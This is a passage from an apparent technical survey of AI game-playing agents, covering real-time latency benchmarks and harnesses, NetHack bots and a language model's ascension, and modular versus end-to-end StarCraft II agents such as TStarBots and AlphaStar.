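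Wang and colleagues compared TaskFrame with JARVIS-VLA, a single seven-billion-parameter model that produces keyboard and mouse actions directly. TaskFrame killed the target in 51% of combat episodes, compared with 31% for JARVIS-VLA. TaskFrame's advantage was largest with cows (67% to 17%), but JARVIS-VLA did better with pigs (50% to 42%). In mining, JARVIS-VLA succeeded every time and TaskFrame 96% of the time.

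These tasks hardly tested planning, since each would be only one step in a longer plan. The animals started a few blocks away, the mining agent stood inside a chamber made of the target block, and each episode lasted at most 400 game steps, or 20 seconds. The two systems were also trained differently, so the split into two networks may not explain the whole gap.

An experiment within TaskFrame is more informative about the connection between the layers. The executor succeeded in 51% of combat episodes with the correct embedding, 25% with an empty one, and 13% with one for a different goal, so it does act on what the planner supplies. In a separate test on recorded games, Wang and colleagues replaced the planner's steps with the annotators' own. This only slightly improved predictions of the human player's actions, so most of the remaining error was in execution.

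Unlike the soldiers in F.E.A.R. (2005), TaskFrame does not replan after a failure. It also cannot detect when a step is finished, so an outside program has to advance it to the next one. A person can read the planner's list of steps, but the executor receives only the embeddings, so the text is indirect evidence of the executor's goal.

### What delay costs

Most tests of language models in games pause the game while the model thinks. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how models perform without the pause. Their benchmark, RealtimeBench, has 180 tasks in six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. The models read a text description of the game and choose from the legal actions. Scores measure progress from 0 to 100.

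OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response. Minecraft would advance by roughly 380 steps in that time, almost the full length of a TaskFrame test. GPT-6.1 Sol beat Jev, a fast model that scores ready-made choices, in five of the six types when the games were paused. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points, while Jev, which answered in about half a second, averaged 13.51.

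Much shorter delays can also be fatal. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model read the board, but the model took 824 milliseconds to answer and the snake moved every 667. The snake had therefore gone one cell further by the time it turned, and the turn led to its death. But speed alone was not enough. Another model, Open-Jev-2B, answered in 0.41 seconds and scored only 1.65, and no model averaged more than 16.62 without further help.

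Fast models seem to lose little when a game doesn't pause while they decide. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested six models that take between 0.37 and 1.14 seconds per decision, using a collection of browser games called GameWorld. Without the pauses, their progress changed by between −6.7 and +3.4 percentage points, and no change was larger than twice its standard error.

A slow model can still outplay a faster one. In the shooter benchmark *ROAR* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a typical delay of 3.2 seconds, fell from an average of 0.87 in turn-based play to 0.34 in the harder of two real-time settings. Qwen 3.5 9B, which usually answers in a tenth of a second, fell from 0.10 to 0.07. With a three-second delay, Gemini could still make enough good decisions to win, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol, with a 19-second delay in RealtimeBench, could make almost none.

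These results also depend on the speed of the servers running each model. *Realtime-Bench* (2026), a different benchmark with a similar name, avoids this by advancing the game by a fixed amount for every token, or piece of text, the model generates.

### Keeping the game going while the model thinks

*AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the loss to the harness, the software that gives a language model the game state and carries out its decisions. An existing harness, VISTA, carries out at most one action per model call. With GPT-6.1 Sol, VISTA's success rate on GameWorld fell from 84.1% to 42.9% when the clock ran.

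The AutoPILOT harness lets the model write a short Python program that reads the screen and acts about every 0.4 seconds, for up to two minutes. A call to GPT-6.1 Sol typically took 6.1 seconds, so the program could make about 15 moves in that time. In one space shooter, the model lost three times, then won by writing a program that found the ship and nearby bullets by their colours and dodged while firing.

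Such a program is a skill, and it has to be interruptible. It can return control when it reaches its goal or encounters something it was not written to handle. The harness also calls the model if the game is waiting for a choice, if two minutes have passed, or if most of the screen changes and then stays still. Sutton and colleagues' interruption rule would require asking a slow language model at every step whether to switch, which would bring back the delay. AutoPILOT therefore relies on signals of change that take little compute to check.

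AutoPILOT's score on GameWorld fell by only 2.9 points when the games ran in real time instead of being paused, while VISTA's fell by 41.2. On 120 other browser games, AutoPILOT succeeded in 68.6% of real-time episodes and VISTA in 38.3%. But AutoPILOT also led by 17 points when those games were paused, so more than half of its 30-point real-time lead was not due to the games running in real time. Each episode allowed 100 calls to the model, which limited VISTA to 100 actions, while AutoPILOT could send up to 2,000.

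Asynchronous planning goes further by letting the model think while another part plays. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) applies this to the shooter Doom. A background process chooses a course of action, such as turning right until the hero is aiming at the rightmost enemy, and a faster routine picks the action for each frame. AutoPILOT makes little use of this because its model usually waits while a program runs. Thinking and acting overlapped for only 2.3–3.5% of the model's working time, so AutoPILOT's gains come mainly from longer skills.

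Another way to cover the thinking time is to keep a queue of committed actions. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) trained a small model with a simulated delay of three seconds in games that advance every 200 milliseconds. The queue must hold 15 actions to keep the agent moving until the model's next answer. The model sees the queue, so it can plan from the point where those actions will end. The drawback is slower reactions. If an enemy appears just after the agent has committed to 15 actions, the agent continues with them for three seconds. A longer queue would allow for a slower model but delay each new decision further.

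Pan and colleagues used the slower model, GPT-6.1 Sol, only between attempts. It studied Jev's failures, tried out corrections in paused games and wrote instructions for Jev to follow. Two rounds of this raised Jev's average from 13.51 to 24.19. The method needs a game that can be saved and replayed, which a live match against other people does not allow.

A character has to do something even when the planner has sent no new order. RealtimeBench keeps the last control active, so Mario runs on into an enemy while the model is still computing whether to jump. A safe default does little harm if the planner is late. A F.E.A.R. soldier in danger runs away if he can find a path to safety and otherwise hunkers down. PUBG Ally's behaviour tree can defend Ally without an order from the language model.

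The right default depends on the game. Zhao and colleagues sorted their 120 games by what happened when all input stopped for a minute. In 40 of them nothing changed, so waiting was safe. In another 40, an idle player lost health, a life or the whole attempt, so the default has to be dodging. VISTA won 16.7% of its real-time episodes in those games, and AutoPILOT won 62.5%.

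## NetHack from 2021 to 2026: hand-written strategies, trained networks and language models

NetHack waits for the player's next key, so an agent can think slowly without a penalty. The difficulty is surviving long enough in a single life to win. Players call winning "ascending" because the hero becomes a demigod. No entry in the 2021 contest came close to ascending. In September 2026 a language model ascended on its third attempt, and by November a search program could find a winning sequence of inputs for most dungeons within five minutes.

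### Wins before the contest

Before 2021, programs had won only older versions of NetHack. In *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) count two such wins before they began working on the game in 2020. The first was by BotHack, according to NetHackWiki. *BotHack* (krajj7) describes the program as a framework for writing bots that needs no changes to the game, so the bots can play on the same public servers as people.

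Hambro and colleagues point out that early bots often made progress by exploiting bugs and weaknesses that the game's developers have since removed. One well-known exploit was pudding farming. A black pudding is a monster that splits in two when an iron weapon hits it, and in older versions each pudding could leave useful items when it died, so a player could breed and kill puddings for an almost unlimited supply of items. Repetitive tasks like this suit a program, and NetHackWiki mentions a script that pudding farmers used to automate their prayers and offerings.

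The second winner, SWAGGINZZZ, won in 2019 by predicting the game's dice rolls. These rolls come from a random number generator, a formula that turns a starting number into a series of random-looking numbers. Anyone who works out the generator's current state can calculate every later roll, and SWAGGINZZZ did this with a cluster of cloud computers. It also manipulated the generator without using up game turns, which let it skip bad rolls. The project's own page, *SWAGGINZZZ*, reports a win in 2,087 turns and 7 minutes 15 seconds. A human played the first six minutes, looking for a fountain. The game's developers soon closed the loophole.

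### The 2021 contest

The NetHack Challenge, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, used NetHack 3.6.6, which no bot had beaten as far as the organisers knew. It ran for 144 days and drew 483 entrants and 631 submissions. It offered $20,000 in prizes across four tracks: the best agent overall, the best that made substantial use of a neural network, the best that used none (the symbolic track), and the best from a university or an independent researcher. No agent could enter both the neural and the symbolic track, because the organisers wanted to compare the two approaches directly.

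The ranking counted ascensions first, then the median in-game score, then the mean. No agent ascended, so the median decided the result. An agent could raise its median by doing better in its ordinary games, and the game assigned heroes from all of NetHack's roles, so entrants put much of their effort into the weaker roles. Some agents quit a game once they had passed a certain score, to save time for the rest of the test.

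The best of the three symbolic bots at the top of the ranking had nearly three times the median score of the best entry in the neural track, and its best single game scored five times as high. The neural track's winner was RAPH, the hybrid whose network handled only fighting, so these figures understate the gap between written code and a network trained end to end. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) put the gap between symbolic and neural agents at a factor of more than four.

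The neural entries still achieved a median score almost five times that of earlier reinforcement-learning agents. The runner-up in their track, KakaoBrain, trained its networks from scratch. It used separate networks for five weak roles, such as the Tourist and the Healer, and trained each network for 10 billion steps on four machines with 16 graphics cards in total. Its developers also divided each decision into parts, such as the type of action, the direction and the item, because the same key can mean "apply a tool" in one situation and "choose item a" in another.

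Hambro and colleagues attribute the result mainly to strategy. A programmer can write "find Minetown" (a town in a side branch of the dungeon) as a routine and state when to run it. A network has to discover such behaviour from rare rewards while choosing among more than a hundred keys. Nobody had a good way to give a network the knowledge in NetHack's player guides either. However, the contest compared what teams could build in a few months, so it is weak evidence about the limits of either approach.

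### How AutoAscend works

AutoAscend, the winner, has two main parts. The first reads the screen and records the layout of levels the hero has left, where each staircase leads, which monsters are peaceful, what the hero is carrying and how old each corpse is.

The second part makes decisions using skills that the developers call strategies. Piterbarg and colleagues counted eleven in the code, including routines for fighting, eating and solving Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle inside the dungeon. At every step, a global controller chooses which strategy supplies the next action by testing predicates, which are true-or-false conditions on the game state.

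Strategies share simpler routines called sub-strategies. For example, "arrange items" is part of both "follow guard", which gets a hero out of a bank vault, and "check altar", which is itself part of exploring. Improving "arrange items" therefore improves every strategy that calls it. The longest chain of calls runs five levels down from the controller.

Strategies can also interrupt one another. If a monster appears while the hero is exploring a level, the controller interrupts exploration to start combat. If the hero's health then falls too low, emergency healing interrupts combat. The developers built a display that lists the active strategies beside every key press, so they could see which strategy caused a mistake.

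The combat strategy picks the highest-scoring of 34 actions. Thirty-two of these are moving, striking, shooting or zapping a wand in each of eight directions, and the other two are writing "Elbereth" and waiting. The strategy simulates how a wand's ray would bounce off walls, and it avoids striking certain monsters, such as the floating eye, which paralyses anyone who hits it. The developers took their damage calculations from NetHack's code and the players' wiki.

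AutoAscend's rules for food show how the records and the strategies work together:

1. Eat fresh, safe corpses from the ground until the hero is full.
2. If there are none and the hero is hungry, eat rations collected earlier.
3. If the hero is fainting, pray, but not within 500 turns of the last prayer.

The first rule depends on the record of corpse ages because eating an old corpse can kill the hero. In up to 12,288 final games each, food poisoning killed AutoAscend's hero 60 times and the hero of CDGPT5, a network that came third in the neural track, 672 times. But a hand-written rule helps only if it is good, since the fourth-placed symbolic bot lost 630 heroes to food poisoning.

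### Where AutoAscend fails

AutoAscend keeps the hero on the first level of the dungeon until the hero reaches experience level 8, a measure of strength that rises as the hero kills monsters. Staying there protects weak heroes but leaves them short of food. Heroes fainted from hunger in 93% of the final games, and 32% of AutoAscend's games ended during a faint. Its third rule contributes to this by delaying prayer for food until the hero has started fainting, and a hero who has fainted can't fight back.

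AutoAscend's success also depends heavily on its starting role. Samurai and Valkyries, who begin with good weapons and plenty of health, did far better than Tourists and Healers. One in twenty Valkyries scored more than 30,000, against a median of about 5,300 over all roles. One in twenty also reached the tenth level of the dungeon, though usually not in the same games. Even these games were far from a win, because the tenth level is only about a fifth of the way down and winning also requires a quest and several special items.

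AutoAscend would not have won just by surviving longer. In about 110,000 games that Piterbarg and colleagues later recorded, its median game lasted 19,991 turns, more than half the length of the game that GPT-6 Astra won in 2026. In a separate test, its hero had on average reached only the third level when the game ended. AutoAscend has good routines for staying alive, but no strategies for most of the objectives that lead to a win.

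### Training networks to copy AutoAscend

Piterbarg and colleagues suspected that networks did badly in the contest partly because they lacked AutoAscend's division into strategies. To test this, they added about a dozen lines of code to AutoAscend so that it recorded the active strategy with every key press. The resulting dataset, HiHack, holds 109,907 games and about 3.2 billion steps.

Piterbarg and colleagues started with the network from CDGPT5, the highest-ranked contest entry that was purely a trained network. Despite its name, CDGPT5 contains no language model. The network takes the map, the latest message and the hero's statistics as input and passes them to an LSTM, a type of network that carries a running summary of the game from step to step. In the original version, one output layer turns the summary into a key press. Piterbarg and colleagues built a second version with two levels.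 One output predicts which strategy AutoAscend was using, and the prediction selects one of 13 smaller networks, which chooses the key. Eleven of these correspond to strategies, one to AutoAscend's opening routine and one to steps with missing labels.

They also tried a larger design that adds a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which looks directly at the last 64 steps. Every network trained for 48 hours on a single graphics card and then played 1,024 new games. These are the mean scores over six training runs:

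| Network | Training | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Imitation | 658 | 931 |
| LSTM with transformer | Imitation | 1,318 | 1,151 |
| LSTM | Imitation and reinforcement learning | 1,204 | 1,551 |
| LSTM with transformer | Imitation and reinforcement learning | 1,326 | 1,346 |

The strategy level raised the LSTM's score by 41% under imitation alone. The gain did not come from the extra size, since a one-level network with a bigger output layer did no better than the original. But the strategy level made the transformer version worse. Piterbarg and colleagues attribute the difference to how each design fit its training data. The plain LSTM had not learned the data well enough, and the strategy labels gave it useful structure. The transformer version had begun to memorise the training games, and the labels did not help it on new ones.

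Doubling the number of transformer layers, which took the network from about 51 to 99 million parameters, lowered the score. The mean score levelled off at around 1,000 as the number of recorded training games grew from 10 to 100,000.

The best agent had one level that chose a strategy and another that chose keys. It learned to choose strategies purely by imitation, and reinforcement learning adjusted only its choice of keys. The agent averaged 1,551 points, while AutoAscend, the bot it imitated, averaged 8,556. Together, the strategy level and reinforcement learning closed only about 11% of the gap between the original imitator and AutoAscend.

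Much of the best agent's advantage in score over the other networks seems to come from staying alive longer on the first dungeon level. In the top training run of each design, this agent, a two-level LSTM, lasted 11,435 turns on average, compared with 8,712 for the one-level version. It reached an average dungeon level of only 1.09, compared with 3.10 for AutoAscend.

Memory may explain part of the remaining gap. When Piterbarg and colleagues removed the LSTM from the transformer design, leaving it with only the last 64 steps, its performance dropped severely. A typical AutoAscend game lasts about 27,500 steps. AutoAscend chooses its strategies using exact records of earlier levels and items, but HiHack contains only the screen, the keypresses and the strategy labels, so a network trained on it has to reconstruct the relevant parts of those records.

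The study gives clear evidence that more recordings alone would not have been enough for these networks to succeed. It gives weaker evidence about scale in general, since none of the networks had more than 100 million parameters or trained for more than two days. They also started with no knowledge of NetHack, whereas a language model can use what it has learned from text about the game.

### GPT-6 Astra wins a game

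That knowledge was of little use to early language models. The best of them averaged 1.57% progress in the *NetHack Learning Environment* of BALROG, a set of game tests for language models. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) explains that a model can describe a monster or an item perfectly and then fail to apply the knowledge during play. Kenny, a blogger, had spent months building harnesses for NetHack, and in January 2026 still believed that a model would need a carefully hand-built one to win.

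On September 21, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ascended with a harness that it had written entirely by itself. Kenny didn't read the code. Astra played version 3.6.7 on Hardfought, a public server, as a dwarven Valkyrie. It came close on its first attempt and won on its third, after 37,140 turns. As far as Kenny could determine, no language-model agent had ascended before.

The harness has four main parts:

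- *Observations.* Astra reads the game as text from a terminal, with some added structure.
- *Actions.* It sends actions in batches, but "without blindly holding down a key", as Kenny puts it.
- *Helpers.* Ordinary code does the tedious parts of play.
- *Memory.* Astra keeps its notes in files instead of in one enormous conversation.

If a monster appears partway through a batch of actions, the hero may keep walking and run into it, the same risk that real-time agents face when they queue actions. A batch therefore needs a stopping rule, as an option does.

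The files serve a similar purpose to AutoAscend's records. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long conversation makes each new call more expensive. With notes in files, the model can look up a fact from thousands of turns ago without rereading everything that happened since.

Astra could consult reference material while playing, including NetHack's source code. The source contains the exact rules, such as how the game calculates damage, but not the layout of the current dungeon. AutoAscend's developers also used this code, and Ryan and colleagues describe reading it as practically a rite of passage for enthusiasts. But Astra could consult the source on its own, while AutoAscend contains only the rules its programmers chose to write in.

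Astra's design falls between a modular agent and an end-to-end policy. A single trained network makes the decisions, but it acts through separate pieces of code that a person could read and change. People wrote both the controller and the skills in AutoAscend, whereas in Astra a model was the controller and wrote its own tools. The win does not show how much those tools contributed, because Kenny did not run a comparison in which Astra had to choose every keypress itself. The CodeHack study did compare results with and without skills.

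A single win also does not show how often Astra would succeed. An agent that wins one game in ten has a 27% chance of at least one win in its first three attempts (1 − 0.9³), so Astra's success rate could still be fairly low. Astra also played a Valkyrie, one of the easy roles, while agents in the 2021 contest had to play every role.

The interface may matter too. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* (2026) found that the research version used in the contest limits what agents can see and do, putting much of the game's complexity out of their reach. Changing some of those limits meaningfully improved performance. Astra connected to the ordinary game. These differences make it impossible to calculate how much better Astra is than AutoAscend, but Astra completed the whole game and AutoAscend never came near doing so.

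### Searching for a path to victory

Two months later, on November 13, 2026, Ryan and colleagues reported a much higher success rate with a different method. They work at Antithesis, a company that tests software by running it with huge numbers of different inputs. Their system found a path to victory within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds, and the median time for those successes was under two minutes. They consider the earlier wins by bots and by Astra narrow escapes that depended on lucky seeds and beginner-friendly roles.

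The system starts from a workload, a program that describes only part of what the player should do, and uses search to fill in the rest. For example, a workload for a dungeon game might fix the order of the main objectives but leave open which way to walk and when to fight. This resembles a controller with a fixed plan and incomplete skills. Ryan and colleagues report that the tool works especially well when capable AI agents use it.

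The search runs NetHack on a deterministic system, where the same seed and inputs always produce the same game. It can save the game at any point, try one continuation, and return to the saved state if the hero dies. Antithesis normally counts a game as beaten once it has found a set of inputs that leads to a win, regardless of how many heroes died during the search.

A long game is much easier to win if the player can restart from saved states. Suppose a win requires surviving 20 dangers in a row, with an 80% chance of surviving each. A player with one life wins with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. A player who starts a new game after every death will face about 429 dangers on average before surviving all 20 in a single game. With a saved state before each danger, a player who fails repeats only that danger. Each danger takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 tries on average, so the whole game takes an average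 of 25 tries.

The real advantage can be even greater, because a restart also provides information. A search program can open a door, see a deadly monster, return to the saved state and go another way, while a hero with one life has to decide without knowing what is behind the door. After a missed attack, the program can also go back and do something else first, which uses up some random numbers and may turn the same attack into a hit. SWAGGINZZZ had to calculate the coming rolls to gain this advantage, but a search program only has to try several futures and keep the best.

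The two methods also produce different kinds of result. A policy gives an action for any state the hero may meet, including ones nobody planned for, while a path is a list of inputs for a single seed. Another seed has different walls, monsters and dice rolls, so the same inputs would probably kill the hero quickly. The search then has to start again, although it can reuse the workload. The success rate of nearly 80% is therefore not comparable with Astra's one win in three attempts.

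A path is enough for software testing, because a programmer can replay a single sequence of inputs that triggers a fault and see what went wrong. A game-playing agent needs a policy if it has to play on a public server, because a character's death there is permanent.

Winning paths could still help to train such a policy. AutoAscend never won, so HiHack contains no examples of the later parts of the game, and a search could supply thousands. But a network trained to copy these paths directly might learn choices that depend on information it won't have when it plays. If the character died behind a door earlier in the search, the final path goes past that door, even though nothing on the screen shows the danger.

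## StarCraft II: six modules or one network

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game from Blizzard Entertainment. Each player runs an economy and an army that can reach a hundred or more units, and play continues while they decide what to do, whereas a NetHack player controls one hero and can think for as long as necessary. Players start with a small base and a few workers, who gather the minerals and gas needed for buildings, soldiers and research. A player who loses every building loses the match. Players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, each with its own units.

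### Why the game is hard for both designs

A StarCraft II player has to build an economy and fight at the same time, using the same resources for both. Training too many workers may lose the game to an early attack, and training too many soldiers may leave the player facing an opponent with a stronger economy later. Fog of war hides everything the player's units can't see, so the player has to send scouts to learn which threat is coming. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe matches of about ten minutes with thousands of actions. Each action combines a command, a set of units and a target, which gives roughly 10²⁶ possible choices at every step.

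An end-to-end policy has to find useful sequences among all these choices. *TStarBots* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a Roach, a Zerg soldier. The player must first turn a worker into a building called a Roach Warren, and can then turn a larva into a Roach for 75 minerals and 25 gas. The game has thousands of such dependencies. A human can read about them in a tutorial, but a network that starts with random clicks has to discover them by chance. *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2018) reports that, at the time, agents trained directly end to end could not beat even the easiest built-in opponent.

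A programmer can write the Roach rule in one line, but the modules in an agent still have to share one budget, one army and, in the research interface PySC2, one screen. To place a building, one module has to move the camera away from a battle that another module is controlling.

### What each module does

The agent that Lee and colleagues built plays the Zerg race. They count six modules but list only these five:

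| Module | What it does | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Worker management | Moves spare workers to bases that have too few, and keeps production running | Hand-written rules |
| Build order | Chooses which unit or building to produce next | A fixed script for two minutes, then a trained network |
| Tactics | Chooses where on the map to send the army | A trained network |
| Micromanagement | Groups the soldiers near an enemy, attacks where most enemies stand and uses some special abilities | Hand-written rules |
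| Scouting | Sends flying units to look for the enemy | Hand-written rules, plus a network that predicts enemy positions |

The build-order network runs every five seconds. It receives the agent's resources and the numbers of its own units, its buildings and enemy units. It gets no map, because Lee and colleagues judged that what to build depends mostly on totals. It picks a type of unit and a quantity of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16. Code around the network blocks anything the agent lacks the resources to build. If the network picks Roaches and the agent has no Roach Warren, the code builds one, so the network never has to learn that Roaches require it.

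The tactics network runs every ten seconds and takes small maps of friendly and enemy units as input. It sends the whole army to a single point, so the agent can't attack one base while defending another. The network sits above faster hand-written routines, much as the language model in PUBG Ally sits above a behaviour tree.

### How a proposal becomes an action

Modules don't act on the game directly. They propose *macros*, which are skills made of predefined action sequences. Building a new base, for example, goes through four steps:

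1. The build-order module proposes the macro and notifies the tactics module, which may send soldiers to guard the site.
2. The scheduler, which decides the order of all proposals, selects the macro.
3. The updater finds the closest free site in its records and expands the macro into actions: move the camera there, select a worker and place the building.
4. The updater sends these actions to the game.

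The updater is therefore both the agent's executor and its memory. It tracks the locations of bases, the units on each side, unfinished buildings and messages between modules. Lee and colleagues wrote this memory by hand so that the networks would not have to learn one.

The agent needs a scheduler because PySC2 limits the number of actions per minute. The scheduler cycles through the modules and runs the oldest proposals first, whereas LuckyMera's priority list ranks skills by importance. If the worker module proposes a tour of four bases and the tactics module proposes a retreat a second later, the retreat has to wait until the camera has visited all four bases, and the army may be dead by then. Lee and colleagues accept this delay because their agent makes few proposals, so queues stay short. They expect that an agent with more detailed control of its soldiers would need a more sophisticated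 scheduler, perhaps a trained one.

### Training one module at a time

Lee and colleagues trained the build-order and tactics networks by reinforcement learning. A reward for winning alone came too rarely, so they used the change in the supply difference:

rₜ = dₜ − dₜ₋₁

Here dₜ is the agent's supply, a measure of the size of its workforce and army, minus the opponent's. If the agent leads by 10 and then kills enemy units worth 5 supply, the lead grows to 15 and the reward is 5. The rewards over a match add up to the final difference in supply. The player with more supply at the end usually wins, but not always.

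The training had four stages:

1. Train the build-order network alongside a simple script that attacks with everything once the army is large enough.
2. Separately, train the tactics network alongside a script that builds only Roaches.
3. Combine the two networks, freeze tactics and continue training the build order.
4. Freeze the build order and continue training tactics.

The agent trained against saved copies of itself and scripted agents with fixed build orders. It did not play Blizzard's built-in bots until the final test.

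To see whether this order mattered, Lee and colleagues also trained both networks together. These are the win rates against the built-in bot called "Harder", the fifth of ten levels, averaged over three training runs:

| Starting point | One module at a time | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 62% | 21% |
| Trained build order | 81% | 35% |
| Trained build order and tactics | 87% | Not reported |

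Lee and colleagues had predicted the gap. When two networks learn at once, each has to adapt while the other keeps changing. The tactics network may have just learned to use one kind of army when the build-order network switches to another.

Training modules in turn while the others are frozen can also leave an agent stuck, even if changing two modules together would make it stronger. For example, flying units need different tactics from ground units, so a build-order network that switches to flying units under frozen ground tactics will do worse and go back to ground units.

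### Results against the built-in bots

The finished agent beat the Harder bot in 87% of matches with the whole map visible, and in 94% with fog of war. In the conference version of the paper, Lee and colleagues give slightly lower figures, 86% and 92%. The agent won less often against the next two levels, Very Hard (57% without fog, 50% with it) and Elite (31% without fog, 60% with it).

Surprisingly, the agent won more often against two of these three bots when fog hid information, even though it had trained without fog. Lee and colleagues suggest that the trained networks cope better with the scouting module's rough estimates, while the built-in bots depend on exact observations. Fog handicaps both players, so the higher win rates may mean only that it hurt the bots more.

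The trained agent clearly outperformed two simple scripted versions of the same architecture, the better of which beat Harder in 64% of matches and Very Hard in 15%. On two maps it had not seen, the trained agent beat Harder in 77% and 82% of matches. It still depended on scripts for most of its modules, and Lee and colleagues judged it far from matching skilled humans.

### TStarBots: a learned controller and a written one

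Sun and colleagues, at Tencent, built two agents in the same year and compared different ways of choosing among skills. TStarBot1 has one trained network that picks from a menu of macro actions. Its designers first considered which decisions were worth learning. When to build a Roach Warren can decide a match, but which worker builds it and exactly where it is placed rarely matter. The network therefore chooses when to build, and code picks a random worker and a random valid spot.

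The full set has 165 macro actions. One hundred of them are attacks, because Sun and colleagues divided the map into nine zones, added a tenth for the whole map, and wrote one macro for every pair of starting zone and target zone. To speed up learning, they used only three of these attacks in the experiments, which left 68 macros. The network chose one about every two seconds, or 300 to 1,200 times per match, and its only reward was the result of the match.

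After one to two days of training on one graphics card and 3,840 processors, the better version of TStarBot1 won 81% of its matches against the hardest built-in bot, which cheats by receiving extra resources. It needed about seven million matches to reach a 75% win rate against that bot. The macro actions made learning possible, but they were not enough to win reliably without a trained controller. A controller that picked them at random won 13.3% of matches against the easiest bot and none against any other.

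TStarBot2 uses hand-written rules throughout. Two strategy modules send commands to four lower modules, for combat, scouting, resources and building, through a shared store of data. It beat the hardest bot in 90% of matches, more often than TStarBot1 did. Yet TStarBot1 won every match between the two by attacking early with Zerglings, fast soldiers that take few resources to build. TStarBot2 had no rules for defending against this.

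A win rate against one kind of opponent can be a poor guide to how an agent will do against another. TStarBot1 had trained against built-in bots, and it won only two of 11 informal games against good human players. The humans beat it consistently once they worked out that it preferred to attack early.

### AlphaStar: one network and a league

AlphaStar, which DeepMind presented in 2019, uses one network instead of a menu of macros. The network receives a list of visible units, an overview map and game statistics, and an LSTM gives it a memory of the match so far. It picks each action in parts, with each choice depending on the earlier ones. It chooses the type of command first, then when to look at the game again, which units should act, and where. This keeps the outputs manageable, with a few hundred command types, up to 512 units and a grid of 65,536 map positions, whereas a separate output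 for each of the 10²⁶ combinations would be impossible.

Vinyals and colleagues first trained the network to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players from the top 22%. After this training alone, the network ranked above 84% of human players. They then improved it with reinforcement learning through games between agents.

An agent that trains only against itself can go round in circles. It may learn strategy A to beat B, then C to beat A, and then B again to beat C. DeepMind therefore kept old versions as opponents in a league. The main agents met difficult opponents more often, according to this rule:

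P(B) = (1 − w(B))ᵖ / Σ (1 − w(C))ᵖ

P(B) is the probability of playing opponent B next, w(B) is the agent's chance of beating B, and the sum runs over all candidates C. The exponent p sets how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. With p = 2 and three opponents whom the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays the hardest opponent in 71% of its games and the easiest in about 1%. The league also contained *exploiters*, agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. For example, an exploiter could have learned to beat TStarBot1's early attack and forced TStarBot1 to learn another strategy.

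The league trained 12 agents at a time, each on 32 of Google's TPU chips, for 44 days, or about 16,900 chip-days in total. The final agents played anonymously on Blizzard's online ladder and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races, placing above 99.8% of ranked players. Vinyals and colleagues caution that anonymous games don't measure how well AlphaStar would do against someone who could study it over repeated matches, as the people who defeated TStarBot1 did.

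### What "end-to-end" means here

Vinyals and colleagues call their approach end-to-end, and no hand-written skill stands between AlphaStar's network and the game's commands. But its builders supplied a good deal of structure:

- The game interface lists units with their health, position and other properties, so the network doesn't have to recognise them in an image. The list includes facts that a human must infer or remember, such as how soon a visible unit can attack again.
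- Commands come as functions with defined arguments, such as who should act and where.
- A summary of a human strategy, including the first 20 units and buildings, guided much of the training. Agents could earn extra rewards for following it, and a penalty discouraged them from straying far from the imitator's behaviour.
- A separate program limits the agent to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, to keep the contest with humans fair.

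AlphaStar chose its own strategy in its ranked games, but human examples were essential to its training. In a smaller experiment on one map, the full method reached an internal rating of 1,540. Without human data it reached 149, below the built-in Very Easy bot's 418. Imitation solved the problem of the flying units because the network could already build and use them before it began learning by trial and error.

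AlphaStar's success therefore shows that a single network can learn skills and strategy together without a programmer writing the skills, but not that it can discover them from wins and losses alone.

### Unequal budgets and opponents

The three projects have one test opponent in common, the Elite bot:

| Agent | Training | Wins against Elite |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Games against itself and scripts, with 18 parallel processes | 31% without fog, 60% with it |
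| TStarBot1 | Games against built-in bots, on one graphics card and 3,840 processors | 90% |
| TStarBot2 | None | 99% |
| AlphaStar, imitation only | Recorded human games | 96% |

Even in this comparison, the conditions differed. The first three agents played Zerg against Zerg, while AlphaStar's figure comes from Protoss against Protoss. Lee and colleagues kept the human-like camera interface, while Sun and colleagues gave their agents direct control of every unit. TStarBot1 had also trained against other built-in bots.

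The table shows that hand-written rules and imitation of humans could both nearly always beat the Elite bot. AlphaStar's advantage appeared in games against people, where TStarBot2 won two of nine. But AlphaStar also used thousands of times as many chip-days as TStarBot1, and almost a million human games that neither modular project used. Nobody gave a modular agent the same data and hardware, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from the design. As with OpenAI Five, the success of a single network shows that hierarchy isn't required, but not which design works better with limited data and hardware. In 2018, the macros made it possible to learn the full game in two days with one graphics card.

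### Parameterised skills under a language model

Later work replaced the trained controller with a language model, which starts with some knowledge of strategy. *Empowering LLMs with Parameterized Skills for Adversarial Long-Horizon Planning* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this in MicroRTS, a much simpler strategy game on a small grid. The paper's system, PLAP, gives the model five hand-written skills: deploy a unit, harvest minerals, construct a building, produce a unit and attack.

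A *parameterised skill* takes arguments, like a function in a program. Formally, it is an option whose internal policy also depends on a parameter θ, such as the type of unit to use and the type of enemy to attack. TStarBot1 needed 100 macros to cover every pairing of ten starting zones with ten target zones, but a single parameterised attack skill could cover them by taking the two zones as arguments.

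The model writes a new plan every 100 game steps. Between plans, an executor recalculates the actions of every active skill at each step and carries out only the first one. If a soldier is chasing an enemy worker and the worker turns left, the soldier turns too. The executor also removes a skill from the plan once its stopping rule applies. Recalculating at each step keeps movements up to date, but a poor choice of target can last until the next plan.

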